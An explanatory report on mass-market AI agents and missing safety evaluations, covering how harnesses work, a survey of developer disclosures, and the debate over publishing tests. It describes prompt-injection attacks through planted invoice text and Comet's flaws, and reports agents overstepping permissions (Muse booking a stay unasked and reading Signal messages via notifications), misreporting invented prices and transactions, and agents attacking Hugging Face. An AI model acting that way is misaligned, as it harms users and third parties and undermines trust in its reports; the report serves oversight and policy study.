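# Releasing AI agents to a mass public without published safety evaluations

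## What changes when AI models act for a mass audience

An AI agent is an AI model that uses other software to carry out a series of actions towards a goal, with limited human input. The model is usually a language model of the kind behind ChatGPT. The actions can be trivial, like searching a mailbox, or expensive, like paying for a holiday. A chatbot built on the same model only produces an answer, and a person has to take any action that follows.

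In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could carry out whole tasks for a user on its own computer. One example in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) is a request to plan and buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four. In 2026 Google released Gemini Spark, and Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released Muse. OpenAI then released Dots, agents that keep working between conversations.

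Developers have published very different amounts of evidence about how they tested their AI agents, and in some cases almost none. Some people want the safety tests made public before a release, while others would let developers test privately and fix problems that appear in use. There is also a case for restricting what an agent can access, whatever the tests found.

### One bill, step by step

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot open a mailbox on its own, so developers build software around it, called a harness, that supplies tools, memory and permissions and runs the actions. To search the mailbox for the word "invoice", for example, the model produces a request in an agreed format, which developers call a tool call. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then produces another request,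 and the loop continues until it produces an answer with no request in it.

Much of what a customer thinks of as the agent is in the harness. According to Business Standard's *Gemini Spark arrives for Google AI Ultra users*, for example, Spark has a browser on a remote machine, a remote computer that can execute code, schedules that start a task at a set time or when an event occurs, and "skills", which are stored instructions the user can reuse. It can forward email and delete files. All of this would remain if Google replaced the model.

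A connector lets an agent read from another service or act in it. Dots can use more than 10,000 plug-ins and services, including Gmail, Slack and the grocery service Instacart, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). The user grants access when linking an account, and the harness then applies rules about which actions run at once and which wait for consent. When OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026, Business Standard reported that users could write their own rules, but that changing a password or permanently deleting data would require explicit consent regardless of those rules. OpenAI has since added a wallet, built with American Express, Chase, Mastercard and Visa, in which the user confirms every purchase, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

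Suppose, then, that a user has connected a mailbox and a wallet and types: "Pay the plumber's bill that came this week."

1. The harness assembles the text for the model: the developer's standing instructions, a list of the tools, whatever the product has stored from earlier conversations, and the user's sentence.
2. The model produces a tool call, a mailbox search for "plumber" and "invoice". The harness checks that the user has connected the mailbox, runs the search and returns three messages.
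3. The model requests the full text of the likeliest message. The harness fetches it. Words that a stranger wrote now sit in the same text as the user's instruction.
4. The message contains an amount, $240, a due date and a link. The model requests the linked page, and the harness opens it in a browser on a remote machine.
5. The model requests a payment of $240. A rule in the harness holds every payment for confirmation, so a prompt appears on the user's phone, and the user approves.
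6. The harness makes the payment and returns a receipt. The model produces one line for the user, with no tool call in it, and the loop ends.

The user made two decisions here, to ask and to approve. Between those decisions, the agent chose the message, read the amount and relied on the link, and the user may have seen none of it.

### How much the user still decides

That share differs from product to product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) describes thirty prominent agents as of 31 December 2025 and grades their autonomy by the user's role. At L1 the user is an operator, who directs the work and makes the decisions. At L2 the user is a collaborator, who plans and carries out the task with the agent. At L3 the agent leads and the user is a consultant, who supplies preferences or advice. At L4 the user only approves the agent's next action at certain points, and at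 L5 the user only watches.

The plumber's bill above is an L4 task. With an L1 product, the user would ask where the invoice was and then pay it by hand. An L5 version would be a standing order to pay any household bill under $300 as it comes in, without a prompt.

The Index counts a product as an agent only if it reaches at least autonomy level L2, chooses its own tools, makes three or more tool calls in a row without help, and can change something on a computer as well as read it. Chat assistants mostly fell between L1 and L3. Browser agents sat at L4 and L5, and some, such as Comet from the search company Perplexity, gave users hardly any way to intervene once a task had begun. Business agents often ran at L3 to L5 after set-up, because events such as a new email started them with nobody present. Staufer and colleagues add that more autonomy is not necessarily better.

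A single product can cover most of the scale, which matters more for a mass public than for programmers. ChatGPT agent ranged from L2 to L4, in the same chat window people used for plain questions at L1. A person who has asked many harmless questions there may not notice that the next request will trigger a purchase.

Spark, Muse and Dots all came out after the Index closed, so its grades do not cover them. As their makers describe them, they mix L4 and L5. Meta says Muse needs explicit permission before it sends an email or completes a purchase, according to Infobae's *Muse, app de IA de Meta, superó los 10 millones de descargas* (2026). Between those approvals, it runs on its own virtual computer and keeps working after the user closes the app, according to Exame's *Muse, IA da Meta, supera 10 milhões de downloads nos EUA* (2026). An approval requirement covers only the action it applies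 to, so in the bill example the agent has read the mail long before it needs permission to pay.

### Four ways for the bill to go wrong

Emails can carry planted instructions, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. Somebody writes text for the model to find, and the model follows it as though the user had typed it. Without knowing who the user's real suppliers are, a fraudster can send a message headed "invoice" that tells any AI assistant reading it that the bank details have changed, or that it should forward the last three bank statements before it pays. The attack works because the model receives the user's request and the stranger's message as one body of text, and has to infer which part carries the user's authority. Staufer and colleagues summarise several such vulnerabilities that researchers found in Comet during 2025. The content of a malicious web page could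 run as commands, and specially made links could extract data from services that the user had connected.

If the user pastes the same email into a chatbot, the likely damage is a wrong account number on the screen, which the user must still enter at the bank. With the agent, the user may notice the new account number in the payment prompt if they know the old one. But the prompt doesn't protect the bank statements, which the agent will already have sent if the harness lets it send mail without asking.

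The user can also be the one with bad intentions. Suppose a user asks an agent to find every customer named in a plumbing firm's old mailbox and send each of them a bill payable to the user's own account. A chatbot could draft the letter, but someone would still have to collect the addresses, fill in the names, send the messages and deal with the replies. An agent can do most of that work. Approval prompts don't help here, because the person approving is the fraudster. Protection has to come from the model's refusal, limits in the harness or the developer's monitoring.

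When an agent exceeds what the user authorised, it does so in the middle of the loop, where the model chooses how to carry out the task. It might also find an overdue gas bill in the mailbox and pay it, or use a password the user had saved for another purpose. The connection settings may permit each of these steps even though the user never agreed to them, and most disputes about permission arise from that mismatch.

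Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts by Meta staff for a report that appeared in The Straits Times in November 2026 as *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. One employee reported that Meta's Muse agent had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Another received a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service that she had not connected to Muse. Reuters then worked with staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, to try to reproduce the Signal case. When testers prompted Muse to read Signal messages on an Android phone, it bypassed Meta's connector tool and took the text from the phone's notifications, which it had permission to see from the initial set-up. On a Mac, it combined screenshots with Apple's accessibility settings. An iPhone blocked the same request.

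Meta called the examples isolated incidents and said that Muse accesses other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. Both accounts can be true, because the users had granted access to notifications and at least one of them did not know that this included her sister's messages.

An agent can cause harm through ordinary error, without an attacker or any overreach. It might read $240.00 as $2,400, or pick last month's invoice, which the user has already paid. Chatbots make the same kind of mistake, but it has no effect until somebody relies on it, whereas an agent acts on it in the next tool call. The Straits Times reported that, according to Meta employees, Muse had made up prices for products they then bought, at a real cost to them, and had told people about transactions that never took place.

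The evidence in the Reuters report varies in strength. Many of the posts came from a feedback group where Meta employees flag problems to the team that builds Muse, so they show what kinds of failure occur but not how often. The Signal finding is stronger because outsiders reproduced it. The Airbnb booking was described by only one employee, and the report does not establish which part of the system failed.

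It can be hard to tell which failure produced an output, even with the output in hand. Muse sent one Meta employee two bank balances among his regular messages about tides and fishing weather, though he had never connected a bank. The model may have made an error and invented the figures, or the system may have carried somebody else's private data across accounts, which would be far more serious and would suggest a fault in the harness. Meta said that the model had invented many such messages and that the company had already dealt with them. Reuters could not establish which explanation was right.

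Staufer and colleagues also write that chatbots often do harm through a person who acts on their output, for instance by running malicious code the model wrote, while agents can do harm directly. This contrast mostly holds for money, bookings, messages and files, although a conversation alone can hurt a vulnerable person. Someone who copies an account number from a chat window into a banking form has at least one more chance to notice a problem than someone whose agent makes the payment.

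### Who has an agent, and who has a chatbot with a few tools

Reports about consumer agents tend to put very large numbers side by side, and the numbers measure different things.

| What the figure counts | Figure | Date (2026) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who use ChatGPT in a week, for anything | over 1.2 billion | September; same figure in December | Business Standard; Mediasat |
| People who pay for ChatGPT, consumer and business plans together | over 100 million | December | Mediasat |
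| People who use Codex or ChatGPT Work in a week | over 35 million | September | Business Standard |
| Downloads of the Muse app since 8 September | 10.9 million | 20 October | Exame |
| People who use Muse on a given day | 2.5 million | 16 October | Exame |
| People who use Meta's other apps on a given day | 3.6 billion | October | Infobae |

Codex is OpenAI's agent for writing and running code, and ChatGPT Work is its product for longer jobs with several steps. Together they had 35 million weekly users in September, which is the best available count of people who regularly use a full agent from OpenAI. If all of them are also counted in ChatGPT's total, they make up about 3 per cent of it. The number has grown fast, but the exact rate is uncertain because the September figure covers both products and the earlier one covers only Codex, which had just over 5 million weekly users in June,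 according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026). Roughly a fifth of the June users were office workers, and that group was growing more than three times as fast as the developers.

None of these figures counts the users of Dots. At the launch on 29 September, OpenAI limited them to its more expensive plans. According to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), the company opened them on 2 December to the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland, and to the $20-a-month Plus plan; the cheapest individual plan with access had previously cost $100. The hundred million paying customers are therefore a generous upper limit on the number who can use a Dot. That total combines personal subscriptions with business seats, according to *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) by IT之家, a Chinese technology news site. It may well include Go, a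 cheaper plan that was not in the December expansion. Dots are now on by default in company workspaces on the Enterprise plan, according to Mediasat, so some employees will have an agent they never asked for.

The other billion or so people have a chat model with tools that are no longer negligible. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that since 27 October users on every plan, including the free one, can connect their iCloud mail and calendar, have ChatGPT search the mail, and let it update calendar events. Since 2 October, free users in the United States have also been gaining the option to connect their financial accounts for advice on spending. These tools can do much less than a Dot with a wallet. But when a free user connects a mailbox, the model can read text written by strangers, which is enough for planted instructions to reach it. What those instructions can achieve depends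 on the actions that the connectors allow.

The largest figure for Muse, 3.6 billion, counts the daily users of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, most of whom do not have the product. Meta can advertise the app to them, but in October it worked only in the United States and Canada. The download figure is an estimate by Sensor Tower, which tracks app use through samples and statistical models. In November Reuters reported more than 10 million downloads, a rounder number than the October estimate, so the two cannot be used to measure growth. Dividing Sensor Tower's figure for daily users by its figure for downloads gives about 23 per cent, close to Meta's statement that around a quarter of people with a Muse account return each day.

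Both Muse counts could be too low, because people can also use the agent inside WhatsApp without downloading the app, according to The Business Times' *Meta’s new Muse AI app tops charts, draws strong reviews*. The same report notes that Muse is free within limits. Price has limited the use of Dots and Google's Spark, but it is a much smaller barrier for Muse, since an adult in the United States can use a full agent for free.

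Google first offered its Gemini Spark agent to subscribers to its AI Ultra plan. Moon (2026), in *Google is expanding access to its Gemini Spark agentic AI assistant*, reported a wider release in July, still for paying customers. Mediasat reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November, but did not separate consumers from businesses or agent users from other customers.

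Little information is available about Chinese agents beyond product names. Companies incorporated in China developed five of the thirty products in the Index, including ByteDance's Agent TARS and Alibaba's MobileAgent. Three of the five can operate a phone or a computer through its screen. Staufer and colleagues chose products by search interest, company value or the developer's standing in the field, so inclusion shows that a product is prominent but not how many people use it. The Index's coverage also ends before the consumer releases of 2026.

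OpenAI's and Meta's existing audiences still matter because a company can give an agent to a large number of signed-in users by changing what a plan includes. ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to over 900 million in February 2026, according to figures IT之家 compiled from OpenAI's statements. OpenAI took nine weeks to bring Dots from its most expensive plans to a $20 plan.

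### What "no published evaluation" can mean

A safety evaluation tests, under conditions the tester sets, whether a system does harm, how often, and how easily someone can make it do so. This differs from a test of ability. LifeVal, which OpenAI introduced in November, measures how well agents handle errands such as booking classes or ordering groceries, according to Forlini. A safety evaluation of the grocery order would measure how often the agent buys things nobody asked for, or pays the wrong shop after reading a page with a planted instruction.

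When developers publish safety test results, they do so in a system card, a report that describes the tests run on a model or product and their outcomes. Some companies call it a model card. In third-party testing, a body independent of the developer runs the tests, but the results can still go unpublished.

When an agent is said to have been released without a safety evaluation, it may not have been tested at all, or the developer may have tested it without publishing the results. Outsiders can't tell which. Staufer and colleagues therefore coded "None found" where they saw no public information and used "None" only for confirmed absence. A company can easily claim that it tested its product. Meta's spokesman told Reuters that the company conducts extensive internal testing. If that is accurate, Muse was tested before release, but the public still can't tell from his statement what Meta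 tested, against which attacks, or how often Muse failed.

In other cases the developer has published results for the model alone. Exame distinguishes Muse, the product people use, from Muse Spark, the model it ran on at launch. A card for Muse Spark would be evidence about only one component. In the plumber example, a test of the model alone can measure how often it obeys a planted line in an invoice, but not whether the agent asks before it forwards the bank statements, because that depends on a rule in the harness. The model and the product around it also often come from different companies. Almost all the agents in the Index relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, regardless of who had built the product.

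Dots first ran on a single model, GPT-6 Astra. In November OpenAI began routing their tasks among several models to save computing power, starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, and it has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Forlini reports. The user sees the same Dot throughout, but a card for any one of these covers the model behind only some of what the Dot does.

The fullest disclosure is a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, which only four of the thirty products in the Index had at the end of 2025. One was ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had tested for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), invented facts, help with weapons and hacking skill, among other things. OpenAI has since withdrawn the product, and its help page, *ChatGPT agent*, directs users to ChatGPT Work. The card is still evidence about the withdrawn agent, but how much of it applies to Work depends on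 what OpenAI changed, such as the model, the tools or the approval rules.

A system card needs a date because a product can change while it is on sale. Since the September launch, Dots have gained the ability to sign in to websites with saved passwords and to pay through the wallet, and OpenAI plans to give each one its own email address, according to Mediasat. A system card that was accurate on launch day would describe an agent that could not yet make wallet payments.

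## The case for publishing evaluations before release

The case for publishing evaluations starts with the people who bear the risk. Someone who connects a mailbox and a wallet to an agent loses money if it pays a fraudster. An agent can also harm people who never chose to use it, such as the woman whose private Signal message Muse read on her sister's phone. None of these people can inspect the model or the harness, so they can only judge the product on evidence or trust somebody who has. Before a release, the developer holds nearly all of that evidence.

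The developer also has a product to sell. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe the present arrangement as companies "checking their own homework", which they say has a poor record in other industries. A safety test involves many choices, such as which attacks to try, how often to try them and what to count as a failure, and a company in a hurry can make each of them in its own favour without lying. Brundage and colleagues add that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test, or enough detail to tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

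Outsiders could correct for this if they had published evaluations to check. Security researchers do attack products once they are on sale, but by then the public is using them. Leon Staufer, who led the 2025 AI Agent Index, said in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026) that without disclosure, people may learn of a weakness only when somebody exploits it.

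In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute compared AI models with cars and planes, which nobody would rush to market and check for safety later. The comparison supports testing before release, but plane passengers rely on a regulator to read the test reports for them. It is therefore a better argument for independent checking than for publication alone, and many advocates want both.

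### What the developers of thirty agents disclosed

The 2025 AI Agent Index is the fullest survey of what agent developers publish. Staufer and colleagues used language models with web search to collect 95 candidates, and human experts decided which to include. A product had to be an agent, open to the public, usable without programming skill and general in purpose. It also needed at least one sign of importance: at least 10,000 searches (or, for an open-source project, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub), a developer worth $1 billion or more, or a developer with a recognised place in the field, such as a signatory of the 2024 Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Thirty products qualified: twelve chat applications, five browser agents and thirteen platforms for automating business tasks.

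The team filled in 45 fields for each product, 1,350 in all, covering everything from price and legal ownership to memory, stop buttons and safety tests. Seven authors did this work, each handling certain kinds of field across all the products. Another annotator reviewed every entry, and the team settled 37 discrepancies by discussion. They also used GPT-5.2 to check the entries for errors, and gave the companies four weeks to submit corrections. Only 23 per cent of the companies responded at all, and only four of the thirty made substantive comments.

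Eight of the 45 fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment), the kinds of risk the developer evaluated, the results of its own safety tests, third-party testing, performance benchmarks, rewards for reporting flaws, and known incidents. Across the thirty products, the team found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries.

| What Staufer and colleagues found | Products, out of 30 |
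|---|---|
| No results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information about third-party testing | 23 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Published scores on tests of ability | 9 |
| A reference to a general AI safety framework | 15 |
| No documented guardrails | 9 |
| A bug bounty or another channel for reporting flaws | 18 |

The four products with their own cards were ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, although in one passage Staufer and colleagues count only ChatGPT agent and the Google product. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields. The agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had information in one each. Browser agents, which act with the least supervision, lacked 60 per cent of their safety entries, compared with 44 per cent for chat applications and 66 per cent for business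 platforms.

Staufer told the University of Cambridge that developers disclose much more about what their agents can do than about safety. The Index's benchmark row is only weak evidence for this, since nine products had ability scores and five had safety results, and most developers published neither. The blank entries across the Index are stronger evidence. Staufer and colleagues found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries. In the safety fields, 56 per cent of entries were blank, which by subtraction leaves about 8 per cent blank in the other fields.

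In February 2026 the University of Cambridge reported 198 blank entries, and the updated edition on the AI Agent Index website now lists 227. The counts of 25, 23 and four have not changed. An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (2025) by Casper, Bailey and colleagues, found ample information about what agents could do but little about how developers managed risk. That edition used broader criteria and included more academic projects, so comparing the two editions doesn't show whether disclosure is getting better or worse.

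The Index measures disclosure. Staufer and colleagues read public documents in English and Mandarin and ran no tests, so a developer may have tested a product thoroughly despite a blank entry, and a product with a full entry could still be dangerous. They recorded facts about the agent but not its underlying model, so a product built on a carefully documented model could still have blanks. Each product counts once, however many users it has, so "25 of 30" isn't a share of the public. The Index excludes specialised agents such as GitHub Copilot, which only writes code, and its cutoff of 31 December 2025 left out Spark, Muse and Dots.

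### ChatGPT agent and Comet

Two products in the Index, both able to browse the web and act on a user's behalf, show what disclosure lets an outsider do. OpenAI ran ChatGPT agent on a remote virtual computer with limited network access, required the user's approval for sensitive steps such as a checkout, and left the memory feature off at launch. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), dated 17 July, described the agent's tools and connectors along with its tests, so it covered a product and not just a model.

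According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan*, OpenAI gave sixteen security researchers with doctorates 40 hours to attack the agent, and they found seven universal exploits. A customer could use this result to decide whether to connect a company mailbox to the agent, and could ask OpenAI what it had done about each exploit.

Perplexity's Comet worked on its own once a user gave it a task. The AI Agent Index lists "None found" for Comet under developer safety evaluations, third-party testing and benchmarks. Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection and ran a channel for reporting flaws, but it had not published results for the finished product. Much of what the public learned about Comet's weaknesses therefore came from outsiders who examined it after release. Brave, which makes a competing browser, found one of Comet's prompt injection flaws. Comet also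 came under scrutiny for a hidden interface that could run commands on the user's computer, outside the browser.

A buyer comparing ChatGPT agent with Perplexity's product had test results only for ChatGPT agent, and Perplexity's product also asked for permission less often. These differences don't prove that ChatGPT agent was safer. The seven exploits found in it are concerning, and Perplexity may have found and fixed as many in private.

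### Three releases that made the issue public

The public argument about missing safety reports began in 2025 over models, before the consumer agents of 2026. The first big dispute concerned Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released it as a preview in late March without a system card, and advertised it as ahead of its rivals on common benchmarks. The AI policy newsletter Transformer complained in *Google breaks its promises* that the announcement did not mention safety once.

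Google had more or less promised to publish such a report. At the White House in July 2023, it and other companies pledged to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the state of the art, and to include safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. In October 2023 it accepted a G7 code of conduct with a similar clause. In Seoul in May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which call for public transparency except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. The signatories also agreed to explain how outsiders take part in assessing their models. Google told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

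Google's six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 16 April, came three weeks after the model's launch. In it, the company said it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, after the 2.5 series became generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". Experts quoted by Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, thought the model card left out too much for anyone to assess the model's risks.

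A longer report followed in late June, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists the model's card as last updated on 27 June. Google's position depends on not counting a preview as a release. The preview had limits on use, but Google was also offering the model widely to American college students, and the label makes no difference to the risk for a student who uses it.

OpenAI gave a different reason in April for releasing GPT-4.1 with no card at all. It said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. That fits the wording of the White House pledge, which covers only models more powerful than the state of the art. But Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an earlier model. OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4o had found some risks, though below the level that would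 block a release. Without a report, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level.

A model can also be weaker than the best available and still be easier to misuse. SplxAI, a company that sells red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), set GPT-4.1 up as a financial adviser with eleven safety instructions and ran more than a thousand simulated cases. It found the model three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse, CyberScoop reported. SplxAI had written the instructions for GPT-4o and reused them unchanged, which may explain part of the difference. It also has a commercial interest in finding faults. The result would still be useful to a company that switched from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and kept its old instructions.

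OpenAI did publish some results a month later. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025) reported scores from a new Safety Evaluations Hub as the model reached paying ChatGPT subscribers and a smaller version became the default for free users. GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 out of 1 against jailbreaks collected from people, but only 0.23 on StrongReject, a set of jailbreaks from academic research. Programmers had been building on GPT-4.1 since April without these scores.

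OpenAI and Anthropic also ran safety tests on each other's models, including GPT-4.1, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. OpenAI acknowledged that Anthropic had found several areas for improvement in OpenAI's models, including their willingness to cooperate with misuse. Testing by a competitor is more independent than testing by the developer, but the public already had GPT-4.1 when these tests took place.

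xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave no reason when it released Grok 4 in July 2025. It did not answer questions about whether a system card existed, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied that the company had done no safety testing and said that it had run evaluations for dangerous capabilities, but he did not give the results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly.

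Users discovered that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. When asked for its surname, it searched the web and answered "MechaHitler", which an earlier version of Grok had called itself a week before. xAI changed the model's standing instructions and published the changes.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) was last updated on 20 August, more than a month after the release. It has more in it than the silence in July might have suggested. On AgentHarm, a set of malicious tasks for models with tools, Grok 4 went along with 14 per cent of the requests. On AgentDojo, which measures whether planted instructions can hijack a model, attackers succeeded 2 per cent of the time. The company gave both figures only for the version it sells to programmers and businesses, and left the column for its consumer apps blank. It also disclosed that earlier generations of Grok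 had been willing to help with serious crimes and easy to hijack with injected instructions. People who had used those earlier versions would have had good reason to want that information at the time.

Because the card came late, it is also hard to tell which version of Grok 4 it describes. In August, xAI reported results for the version "now available" to customers and credited much of its good behaviour to its standing instructions, which the company had changed since the July launch. The results therefore don't show how the model behaved at launch.

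### Untested, or only unpublished?

An obvious objection is that a developer may have tested a model without publishing a model card, and this is often true. Google said from the start that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hendrycks said the same of Grok 4, and xAI had released results by late August, so a critic who concluded in July that the company had nothing to report would have been wrong.

When Google published a six-page model card without red-teaming results, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, offered two possible explanations. Google might not have finished its safety tests before releasing the model, or even by the time it published the card. Or it might have finished them and adopted a new policy of withholding the results until every user had the model. Readers of the card could not tell whether Google had been seriously careless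 or had only delayed publishing its results.

Advocates can therefore accept the point about testing and keep their conclusion. A careless developer could issue a statement like the one Google sent to Nolan and Kahn, or like Meta's assurance about Muse, as easily as a careful developer could. Silence may count slightly against a company, since good results are worth advertising, but companies also keep quiet for legal and commercial reasons.

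The dispute over outside testers followed a similar course. In April 2025 Google did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of a breach of trust, as Nolan reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025). Google then said that the institute and other third parties had tested the model. If Google's account is right, the public had gone five months without knowing about this testing. The statement gave no dates or findings, so it did not establish whether the institute had access to the model before its release.

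### What advocates ask for

In a letter published by the campaign group PauseAI, the lawmakers made fairly modest demands. They asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can access a model, so that a public preview would count as a release. They also asked it to publish safety evaluations on a set timetable for every future model, and to name the government agencies and independent testers involved, with the exact dates of their work. Bankston went further and wanted lawmakers to enforce transparency requirements, because companies had not kept their voluntary promises.

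Brundage and colleagues think publication is necessary but not enough. They argue that many important details are confidential for good reason and take an expert to interpret. For instance, a full account of how a company detects hijacked agents would also help somebody trying to avoid detection. They propose that independent auditors get secure access to non-public information, check the company's safety claims against it, and publish conclusions that others can rely on. Companies already give financial auditors and potential buyers this kind of access under strict terms. The paper has several dozen authors from universities, think tanks and testing organisations, though they do not necessarily all endorse every claim.

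The auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or user data, and wider social effects such as addiction. They would examine the company as a whole, including systems it uses only internally, because testing one component can miss a danger that arises from how the parts work together. For an agent with a wallet, they would examine the payment rules and the monitoring team as well as the model.

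The public would get a report in a standard format covering the audit's scope, conclusions and reasoning, with sensitive passages summarised or removed. The board and senior executives, and in some cases regulators, would see the full version. Each report would also carry one of four AI Assurance Levels, showing how much confidence it deserves. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues want it as the minimum for all developers of frontier systems, defined as those no more than a year behind the state of the art. At level 2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4, and the paper calls for research to make them possible.

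Independence is harder to arrange than access. If the developer pays the auditor and can choose another next year, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers. They also want a body to oversee auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, modelled on the board that supervises accounting firms in the United States. They write that other ways of paying for audits need urgent study.

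The proposal fits OpenAI or Google better than much of the Index, where most companies build agents on another company's model. HubSpot, whose business agents run on OpenAI's models, told customers that a security firm had tried to break into its system, but published neither the method nor the results. An audit of only one of these two companies would miss either the model's internals or the permissions HubSpot's customers give their agents.

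Brundage and colleagues want periodic reviews of slow-moving matters such as management, automated monitoring of things that change daily, and a fresh review after a serious incident or a new release, rather than a single certificate. Every finding would state the conditions under which it holds and would lapse when they no longer did. This addresses the problem of a card that describes an outdated version of the product, but a review triggered by a release is a weaker safeguard than one that must be finished before the release. Those who insist on evidence beforehand need the review to come first, and they have to decide which changes are big enough to delay. OpenAI began running Dots on new models within about two months of launch and added a wallet soon afterwards. The wallet is an easy case, because it let the agent do something new with the user's money. A change of model is harder to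 judge, since the agent may become more or less likely to fall for a planted invoice without the user noticing any difference.

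## The case for releasing on the developer's own tests

A developer that releases an agent without publishing an evaluation can defend the decision with two arguments. The first is that some faults appear only when real people use a product, so delaying the release would not reveal them. The second is that a company that could lose customers or be sued already has reason to test carefully, whether or not it publishes the results. OpenAI relies mainly on the first argument. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the second in September 2026, a week after Muse came out.

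### Learning from use

Under a policy it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases a system early and with limits, watches what happens, and improves the safeguards as it opens the system to more people. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that OpenAI assesses systems before and after deployment because it learns more about their hazards from real use. It also warns that lessons from earlier models may not hold for later ones. The policy has always included testing before release. An older OpenAI statement, *Our approach to AI safety*, promises rigorous testing and feedback from outside experts before any new system comes out.

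When ChatGPT agent launched in July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would describe it to his own family as experimental, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI just launched its new ChatGPT Agent* (2025). He would not trust it with high-stakes work or much personal information "until we have a chance to study and improve it in the wild". He expected attackers to trick agents into giving up private data "in ways we can't predict", and advised people to give the agent only the access a task needed. He said OpenAI would "warn users heavily" and leave them free to take careful risks.

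The agent launched with limits as well as warnings. It asked for approval at checkout, made the user watch while it sent email, and refused to make bank transfers. Its system card came out the same day, so a company can follow this policy and still publish its results. The two sides disagree about what should happen when the results aren't ready or the company would rather keep them private.

The best reason for learning from use is that real life is more varied than a test. Dots can connect to thousands of services, and no laboratory can try every combination. A test with fifty invented invoices probably won't include a plumber's bill sent as a photograph, with last year's bank details crossed out by hand.

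Use also supplies material for better tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes testing the model on conversations that represent difficult cases from the company's live products, chosen because existing models did not yet handle them well. OpenAI built its tests of the actions the model takes through connected plug-ins in a similar way. It also retired two older sets of prompt injection tests because they had become too easy for recent models. Without users, the company would have had to invent more of the hard cases itself.

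Other people can be harmed while a developer learns these lessons. In July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating its agents, they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had not agreed to take part. OpenAI writes that the incident revealed vulnerabilities, and that it then imposed stricter controls on training and evaluation. It later tightened the controls again for its most capable models and paused work that did not comply. The agents were not serving customers at the time, so a rule about public releases would not have prevented the attack.

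How much a company learns from a limited release depends on how long it waits before expanding. OpenAI first offered ChatGPT Wallet, the payment feature for Dots, to adult Pro subscribers in the United States on 13 November 2026. OpenAI planned to learn from early use before expanding, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). By 2 December, the cheaper Plus plan had the feature too, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Nineteen days is long enough to catch a fault that affects many buyers at once, but a wrong charge that people discover on a monthly card statement could easily take longer to come to light.

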